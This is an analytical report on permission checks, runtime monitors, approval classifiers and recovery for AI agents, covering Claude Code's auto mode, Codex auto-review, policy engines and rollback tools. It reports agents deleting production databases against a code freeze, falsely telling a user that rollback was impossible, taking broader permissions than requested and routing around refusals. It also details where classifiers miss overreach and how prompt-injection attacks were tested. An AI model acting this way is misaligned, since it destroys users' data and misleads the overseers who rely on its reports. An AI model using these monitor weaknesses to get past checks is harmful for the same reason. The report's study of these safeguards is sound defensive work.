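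"No refund goes to an account other than the paying card" is a safety property, since the first wrong payment breaks it permanently. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because the refund could still arrive however long a customer has waited, so a monitor can never determine that the rule has been broken. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

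Adding a deadline to the promise to pay the customer turns it into a safety property, because a missed deadline is a definite violation. A monitor still can't enforce it by halting the program, because that doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later accounted for this in the theory by distinguishing events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Ensuring that the customer is paid requires a program that acts, for example by retrying a failed payment.

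Schneider also pointed out that a monitor enforces a safety property if it enforces any stricter one, even one that forbids every execution. This is the difficulty with the Open Agent Passport result.

### Harm spread over several calls

An attacker could ask the shop's agent for six refunds of $90 on the $300 order. Each is below the price and the $100 limit, so the engine permits all six and the shop pays out $540. The Open Agent Passport has the same gap because it evaluates each call separately, and Uchibeke plans to add running totals in the next version.

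The shop can correct its policy by using a running total of refunds on each order, including the one requested. If rule 4 compares the price with this total, the engine denies the fourth refund, which would bring the total to $360. If rule 5 also uses the total, the engine sends the second refund to a manager.

Other rules depend on the order of events. Schneider gives a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which might be used to stop leaks. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second state. This causes many false blocks, since an agent that has read one file can no longer send a message about anything. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a more selective method that records which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each proposed call, so a rule can block only the messages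 that depend on a confidential file.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's request to generate a rule that covers the whole sequence of tool calls. If the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", a list of allowed tools would have to include sending money, and an attacker could then send any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy makes the agent read the list of transactions first, and then allows a payment only to a sender on that list, for an amount that the sender paid in the past week.

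The researchers tested the policies by assuming that the attacker controlled every call the agent made, then checking whether any sequence the policy permitted would complete the attack. This is a harder test than counting successful attacks, because the model's own caution cannot stop an attack. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. A list of allowed tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. Task success stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's. However, long tasks still leave considerable room for harm, since the policies permitted 15% to 38% of the Toolathlon attacks.

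Sapien has the limit that Schneider described. If the agent abandons the task because of a hidden instruction, it makes no forbidden call, so the engine has nothing to block.

Rules that depend on past actions also need a record that all agents share. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It passes the job to two other agents, each with a limit of one, and together they buy two. Even a shared count can fail if both agents read it before either buys anything. The system therefore has to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

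### Approvals that go stale

When the shop's engine defers the $240 refund, minutes or hours may pass before the manager answers. By then another agent may have refunded the order, or the shop may have changed its rules, so the manager's approval must apply only to that exact call in that exact situation. The UT Austin lecture gives sample code for such an approval, which expires after 15 minutes. For the refund, the approval might contain the following:

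| Part of the approval | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the call: $240, this order, this card | A change to the amount or recipient after approval |
| The version numbers of the order record and the policy | A refund based on an old order or old rules |
| An expiry time | Use long after the manager looked at the case |
| A number that works only once | Two refunds from one approval |

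The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text of the call, and any change to the text produces a different code. This is another reason to put calls into a standard form, since otherwise a stray space would invalidate the approval.

Suppose the manager approves the refund at 14:00, when the order record is at version 7. Just before paying, the system does three things.

1. It computes the fingerprint of the call it is about to make and compares it with the approved one.
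2. It checks that the approval has not expired and that the policy version is still current.
3. It asks the shop's database to record the refund only if the order is still at version 7 and the single-use number is unused. The database checks both, marks the number as used and records the refund in one indivisible step.

If another agent refunded the order at 14:05, the record is now at version 8 and the third step fails. The system then stops and prepares a new request for the manager.

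*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates what can happen without the version check. One session of an agent asked for approval to overwrite a protected file. While the request was waiting, another session obtained its own approval and saved a newer version. The system then released the first approval after confirming the user, the file's location, the type of operation and the version of the permissions. It did not check the version of the file, so the old request overwrote the new work. Checking for revocation would not have helped, because nobody had revoked the approval. This was a single run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

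Checking every item separately can also fail. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), approval 3 covers version 7 of a record and approval 4 covers version 8. Someone then revokes approval 4. A request that combines approval 3 with version 8 passes both checks, because approval 3 is still valid and version 8 is current. But no valid approval covers version 8, so the system must check that the approval and the version belong together.

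The third step is indivisible because even a short gap between the check and the payment would leave time for something to change. Wu and colleagues tested whether an approval could be used only once by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use it. In each of 100 trials, exactly one attempt succeeded. Their test used a small program that kept all its records in one computer's memory. The problem is harder when the approval and the payment belong to different companies, because no single database can check both.

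Designers have to choose which facts an approval depends on. If it depends on the whole order record, correcting a spelling in the delivery address will cancel the approval, which is a false block. If it depends on too few facts, the system will miss a change that matters. A 15-minute expiry time gives some protection against changes that nobody thought to check, but not against those that happen within the 15 minutes. A shorter expiry time sends more requests back to the manager, who may begin to approve them without looking.

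The same mistake occurs outside approvals. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls it "checked once, trusted forever" and gives the example of add-on packages for agents. The system checks a package's signature when the user installs it, then relies on that result every time the agent uses the package.

### Gaps between the policy and its effects

The restrictions in a correct policy can fail to reach the service that carries out the action. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

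An engine also depends on an accurate description of what each tool does. If the maker of a report-writing tool begins sending customers' data to an outside company for processing, the tool's name and arguments may stay the same. The engine will then permit the same calls, although they now disclose data that the user never agreed to share. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a list of its effects, such as the data it sends and who receives it, and that someone review the list when the tool changes. Such lists are hard to write for services whose code only their makers can inspect.

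A user may revoke a permission too late to stop an action. If a purchase request times out and the user then withdraws permission, the agent can't retry, but the original purchase may already have gone through. The system should keep counting the item against the limit until the seller confirms whether the purchase went through, but some sellers' systems offer no way to check.

Even a policy that grants an agent only the permissions its plan requires may grant too much, because the agent chose the plan. For example, an agent could analyse some records on the user's own computer or send a larger set to an outside service. An agent that chose the second plan would need every permission it requested, but the user would probably prefer the first. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest that agents look for a plan that works within their existing permissions before asking for more.

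Most benchmarks would miss these problems because they record what an agent did in a particular run. A run in which the agent emails only Alice looks the same whether or not its credential would have let it email everyone else. Zhou and Zhang recommend also measuring the unauthorised actions that remain possible, and making requests time out and permissions change during the test.

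## Approval of a coding agent's actions

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. A fixed rule can't easily separate good commands from bad ones, because the same deletion may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. Whether an action is acceptable also depends on what the developer asked for, so a person or another model has to judge many actions one at a time.

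Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first required users by default to approve every file write and every shell command (a line of text that tells the computer to run a program). In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an alternative in which a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions. Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August 2026. The product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists six modes, with auto mode as the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

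| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folder and a few other actions |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files, and common file commands such as moving and copying |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the classifier approves |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the classifier and other background checks |
| Don't ask | Reading and tools approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
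| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Users can also write their own rules to allow or block particular tools. Blocking rules apply in every mode, including the last.

### Habitual approval

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through the prompts without reading them.

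The two percentages are weak evidence of that. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful user would also approve 97% of them. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, such as the choice of a database, so someone may reject it only because they prefer a different approach.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and such a rule stays in force after the task that prompted it. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or another scripting language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, one of whom had permanently allowed a command that starts a second coding agent with no restrictions.

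Even an attentive user may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

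Habit also seems to affect people who review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period in the same projects, so general leniency does not explain the rise. Better agents could explain part of it, although the researchers found that approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. The study covers code rather than commands, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether people who review an agent's code carefully also check its actions.

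### Three tiers and two stages

A design post of March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes three tiers of actions.

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, always run. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
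2. File edits inside the project folder run without a classifier check, because developers can review them with version control, software that records each change to a project.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review. The classifier first looks for a rule the action breaks, then for an exception, and then for evidence that the user authorised the action. By default, it treats only the current project as trusted, but users can add their company's servers and accounts.

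The approval check has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without written reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run at once. The second stage reasons at length about only the actions the first one flagged before deciding whether to block them.

Suppose a developer says "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a project, and copies may exist both on the developer's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The first stage flags the deletion, and the second should block it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic adapted this example from its log of real incidents.

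### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, an agent trying to delete a file might write that the user had already agreed, or that the file was certainly its own. If the classifier relied on such statements, it would be no more independent than the Therac-25's software interlocks.

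The program also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, it can't always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123", an ID the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. But Anthropic found that adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier wrongly permitted the fewest actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

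Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts in a safer way. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the program looks up what would be lost and tells the classifier. It also looks up whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. The agent doesn't write these descriptions, so it can't slant them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks before and after changes of this kind, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught.

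### The first error rates

Anthropic published these figures for the March 2026 version. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False permits, 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| False permits, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

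The second stage removes most of the false blocks but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked. The false-permit rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated a related request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier pull request (a proposed code change). The agent might respond with a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, but the user has not authorised that. Similarly, approving one deletion does not authorise another an hour later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found made the classifier worse overall.

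Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had been skipping the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed each action. By August it had evidence about how many people review actions that carefully.

### After a refusal

Dangerous actions are rare, so even a low false-block rate can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. At the March error rates, the classifier would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless actions, so about five in six refusals would be mistakes.

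When auto mode refuses an action, the agent receives the classifier's reason as the result of the tool call, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In the example of the branches, the agent might then delete only the local copies or ask the developer what to remove. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running unattended. This handling of refusals reduces the losses from wrong and right refusals (*B* and *D* in the earlier formula), so the gate can be stricter.

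Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for the next step. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked that too.

An agent that looks for another route after a refusal can also defeat the refusal's purpose. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, some participants felt that agents overreached in this way. The user may object to the agent's goal, while the agent treats the refusal as an objection to one command. The limit on repeated refusals gives some protection, but an agent never reaches it if its second attempt succeeds.

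### People and the classifier on the same commands

For its August decision, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The researchers also gave these commands to the classifier.

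| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the testers' decline, but the people who reach 50 prompts may also be those who click fastest.

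A difference this large is not due to chance, but the setting probably exaggerates it. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files, because the projects weren't their own. A developer whose own work is at stake might read more carefully. The dangerous command also probably had little to do with the tester's task, which made it easier for the classifier to catch, since its typical error is to treat a request for something related as consent. The comparison also didn't measure how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked a good command.

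The table also shows that a person would have added little as a second check. Testers refused six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. A person who saw only a few serious cases each day might do better, but the study did not test that.

People do better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. They read plain descriptions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, instead of commands. The session was short, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study had to find one bad command among many good ones.

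Showing Yan's participants fewer prompts did not by itself make them more careful. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions automatically and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Users in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the system referred to them. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. Yan added some of this group's participants later, without random assignment, so comparisons with this group are less reliable than the comparison between the first two.

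### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. It found harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as severe as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

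These are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ between modes even when the risk per session is the same. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm. If the safety system flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind its system flagged.

Users also chose their own mode. The documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so its users may more often work on systems where mistakes are serious. But auto mode allows longer sessions with more opportunities for harm, which would make its lower figure more impressive. The result is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show that switching to auto mode would reduce a given user's risk. A trial that assigned modes at random and counted harm across all sessions could test this.

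### Requests with unstated limits

Independent tests have concentrated on requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher rate of false permits than Anthropic had reported. They warn that the two rates are not comparable because the work was so different.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, examined the cause and tested a remedy. They recorded the actions of three coding agents on tasks such as deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old files from several projects but did not say whose files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the permission checker approved the action.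 Of the 143 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which owner, environment and component the agent was allowed to act on, and had the checkers review the same actions again.

| Checker | False permits, original request | False permits, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
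|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter setting usually reduces one and increases the other. New information also reduced both kinds of error in the hospital alerts. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The classifier therefore has difficulty with consent partly because it lacks information that only the user has.

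The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users would often leave something out. The sample was also small. Claude Code's agent produced only 24 forbidden actions, and with the original requests, its checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of them on three occasions.

A more powerful checker did not make up for the missing rules. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier model with Claude Opus 5.5, false permits fell from ten to one of the 24, but only because the new model declined to answer any of the 197 cases that reached the second stage. Claude Code fails safe by blocking an action when the classifier gives no answer. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

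### Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. According to *Agent approvals & security*, the usual settings let the agent read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder, but give it no network access. The sandbox limits what a command can reach, whatever its purpose, so most actions need no judgement about the user's intentions.

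A separate setting determines when Codex stops to ask for approval. As OpenAI defines the options, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set under "untrusted", asks when it needs to leave the sandbox under "on-request", and does not ask under "never". Users can choose "never" and keep the sandbox, or remove both the approval requests and the sandbox, which OpenAI calls full access. By default the user decides on requests, but in Auto-review mode a second agent does. If that agent fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

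*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

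Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. When OpenAI tested it on real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, it approved 99.1%. Some of this agreement may reflect approvals that users gave out of habit. Auto-review does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox, where the agent can still damage the project's own files.

Auto-review rates both the risk of an action and how far the user authorised it, and it can approve a poorly authorised action if it considers the risk low enough. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the limits stated, it rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. It usually approved them because they were reversible or small, but even a small action, such as cancelling a colleague's job, may matter to the person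 affected.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack the agents with hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The effect of a reviewing agent is clearer in the results for Codex, where Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

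### From approving to interrupting

Before auto mode existed, experienced users were already approving fewer actions individually and interrupting the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

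Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. In this report's terms, they have moved from a permission-based system towards an execution-based one. Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who dislike the tool may stop using it before their 750th session. Some of the extra interruptions may also replace refusals, because a user who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing a prompt, while a user without prompts can redirect it only by interrupting.

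Most interruptions do not seem to be about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures show that experienced users pay attention to the work, but not that they would stop a dangerous command in time. A deletion can finish before anybody reads the command. By January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long.

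Anthropic advises regulators against requiring human approval of every action because it says this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The tester study, published six months later, supports this for routine commands, but it doesn't support relying on interruptions for irreversible ones, which Anthropic estimates made up 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface. The company still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes important changes to live systems.

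A system can also give the reviewer more time by delaying the effects of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that judges a command by what it did rather than by its text. The command runs in an environment that can reverse its changes. If the approver refuses, the system rolls the changes back and gives the agent the reason. The approver could therefore see what an innocent-looking "setup.py" does, but the system could reverse only the effects that the environment contains, not a sent email or an uploaded password.

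## Undoing an AI agent's actions

When no check stops an agent's mistake, the user has to rely on recovery. Recovery works only if a copy of the lost data exists and somebody knows how to restore it. Two companies that lost live databases to coding agents got their data back, but neither had tested a way to restore it beforehand.

### The SaaStr deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which lets users create software by describing it in ordinary language. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live production database, which contained records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

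Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. According to SaaStr's account, he repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. These rules were only instructions, and the agent had direct access to the production database. Lemkin had not realised that Replit also used this database for testing. SaaStr says that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze. The UT Austin lecture identifies the command as "npm run db:push", which changed the structure of the live database and destroyed the records.

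When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it ran a command. The agent also said, falsely, that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost recoverable data.

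Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and restrict the agent to development by default. It would also improve rollback, give the agent the missing documentation and add a mode in which the agent could only discuss plans. According to heise online, the separation started in beta and Lemkin was to receive compensation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

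The separation is the most important of these changes because it works even when the model ignores an instruction. It is a permission-based control, although recovery had restored the data.

It also made recovery more complicated. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which applies only to the development database. Users restore a production database separately, to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days depending on their plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Restoring the data does not restore the app's code, so the user also has to roll the code back to a matching point and publish the app again.

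### A harder recovery

In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the database and servers of an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) gives a detailed account. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Its state file lists everything it manages.

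1. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop without copying the state file. Terraform therefore found no record of the existing system and began to create a second one.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent was working, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the live system, replaced the new one.
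4. The agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates individually. It announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

The command that destroyed the platform was part of a recovery. Grigorev assessed it assuming that the state file listed only the duplicates, but this was no longer true when the command ran. A clean-up based on an outdated check can therefore do more damage than the original mistake.

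The deletion also removed the automatic backups. To get faster help, Grigorev moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. He wrote that without Amazon's copy, the data from older courses would have been lost permanently.

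Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. In his view, letting it both make and execute the changes had removed the safety checks (Fortune, 2026). Claude Code had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, an automatic process restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to confirm that it works.

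### The case for acting first

Lemkin and Grigorev both had to look for a way to recover after the damage was done. The best argument for letting an agent act first assumes that the designer has arranged recovery in advance. Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in *GoEX* (2024), which also described a prototype. They said that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to judge code that has not yet run.

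Suppose an agent writes a script to sort a user's 200 photographs into folders by date. An experienced programmer might need several minutes to find a mistake in the script, and most people could not find it. But anyone can open the folders afterwards and see whether the photographs are in the right place. If they are not, the user can undo the whole operation. For actions that the system cannot undo, GoEX proposed limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by restricting what the agent can reach.

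Later evidence supports half of this argument. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands before they ran, but the study did not test whether they would have noticed the damage afterwards. Some results are easy to inspect, such as a sorted folder, but a wrong figure in row 40,000 of a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months. People who approve commands out of habit may also accept results that way, since reviewing them takes attention too.

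### A file, an email and a payment

Suppose an agent has to correct a supplier's address in a spreadsheet, email the supplier and pay a $1,200 invoice. After doing all three, it discovers that it used the wrong supplier.

Before the edit, the system saved a copy of the spreadsheet, called a *checkpoint*. A rollback puts this copy back, which restores the old address exactly but also removes any good changes made since. It cannot recall the email or the money, which have already reached other organisations. The agent has to compensate for these, for example by sending a second email to apologise and requesting a refund.

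| | File edit | Email | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores the saved copy | Cannot recall the message | Cannot recall the money |
| Compensation | Seldom needed | Send a correction | Request a refund |
| Possible remaining harm | Someone has already used the wrong address | The wrong person has read the message | Fees, delay or the whole $1,200 |
| When a retry is safe | The edit replaces a value instead of adding a line | The first message definitely did not go out | The first payment definitely failed, or the service can recognise a repeat |

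Retrying helps when an action fails or the agent doesn't know whether it worked. It is safe if doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once, a property that programmers call *idempotence*. Changing an address to "12 Mill Lane" is idempotent, but adding a new line with that address is not, because a second attempt adds a second line.

Many payment services make retries safe with an idempotency key, a code that identifies one payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first request and does not pay again. Wang and colleagues explain that this can fail with AI agents because, where a conventional program resends the same request, a language model writes a new one. The new request may differ in content or form, so if the system calculates the key from the request's text, the new key may not match the old one. The service would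 then pay again, and the supplier would receive $2,400. To prevent this, the program around the model can create the key once for each invoice, save it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry.

Restoring an old state can also repeat payments or revive permissions that somebody has withdrawn.

### Rewinding a long task

Recovery tools for agents have developed considerably since GoEX. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's conversation and workspace files before each new decision by the model. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and conversation to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

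The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. The agent could submit its work repeatedly. After each failed submission, it received a description of the first requirement it had not met, and the run ended after five consecutive failures on the same requirement. The researchers compared AgentRewind with three other strategies:

- The agent continues from wherever it is.
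- The agent starts again from the beginning, with notes from earlier attempts.
- The agent continues, but a second model reviews each action first and rejects those it considers unsafe.

One task shows how the strategies differ. An agent had to repair software for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a collection that included six deliberately damaged files without changing them. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting and overwrote the damaged files with valid images. The agent that continued from this point tried to recreate the damaged files, but its versions did not match the originals. The agent that started again got the originals back but lost its finished repairs each time, and it failed 26 times. AgentRewind returned to just before the cataloguing, which recovered the files and kept the repairs. It added a note to avoid the wrong setting, and it met all ten requirements.

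With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents completed 87.8% of tasks using AgentRewind, compared with 62.2% when they continued. AgentRewind also did better than the other two strategies. The researchers then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
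| No notes from failed attempts | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding, probably because the conversation then described the files as they had been before the changes, so the agent's state estimate was wrong. Rewinding without notes was also worse than not rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues explain that the agent then loses what it learned from the failed attempt and is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

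Of the strategies tested, the one with a safety reviewer is the closest to a permission-based system. With GPT-5.4, it did much worse than continuing without a reviewer, and with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it did about the same. This is a poor test of permission checks in general, because the agents worked in disposable workspaces where a destructive command could only spoil the task. The reviewer's false blocks lowered the score, and there was no serious harm for it to prevent.

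The tasks also suited rewinding because many involved operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, although the researchers confirmed that every task could be solved without it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain over continuing was much smaller: rewinding scored 83.1%, continuing 78.7% and starting again 70.8%. In both tests, the agent learned from an outside evaluator that its work was wrong, but an agent updating a supplier's address would usually have no such evaluator.

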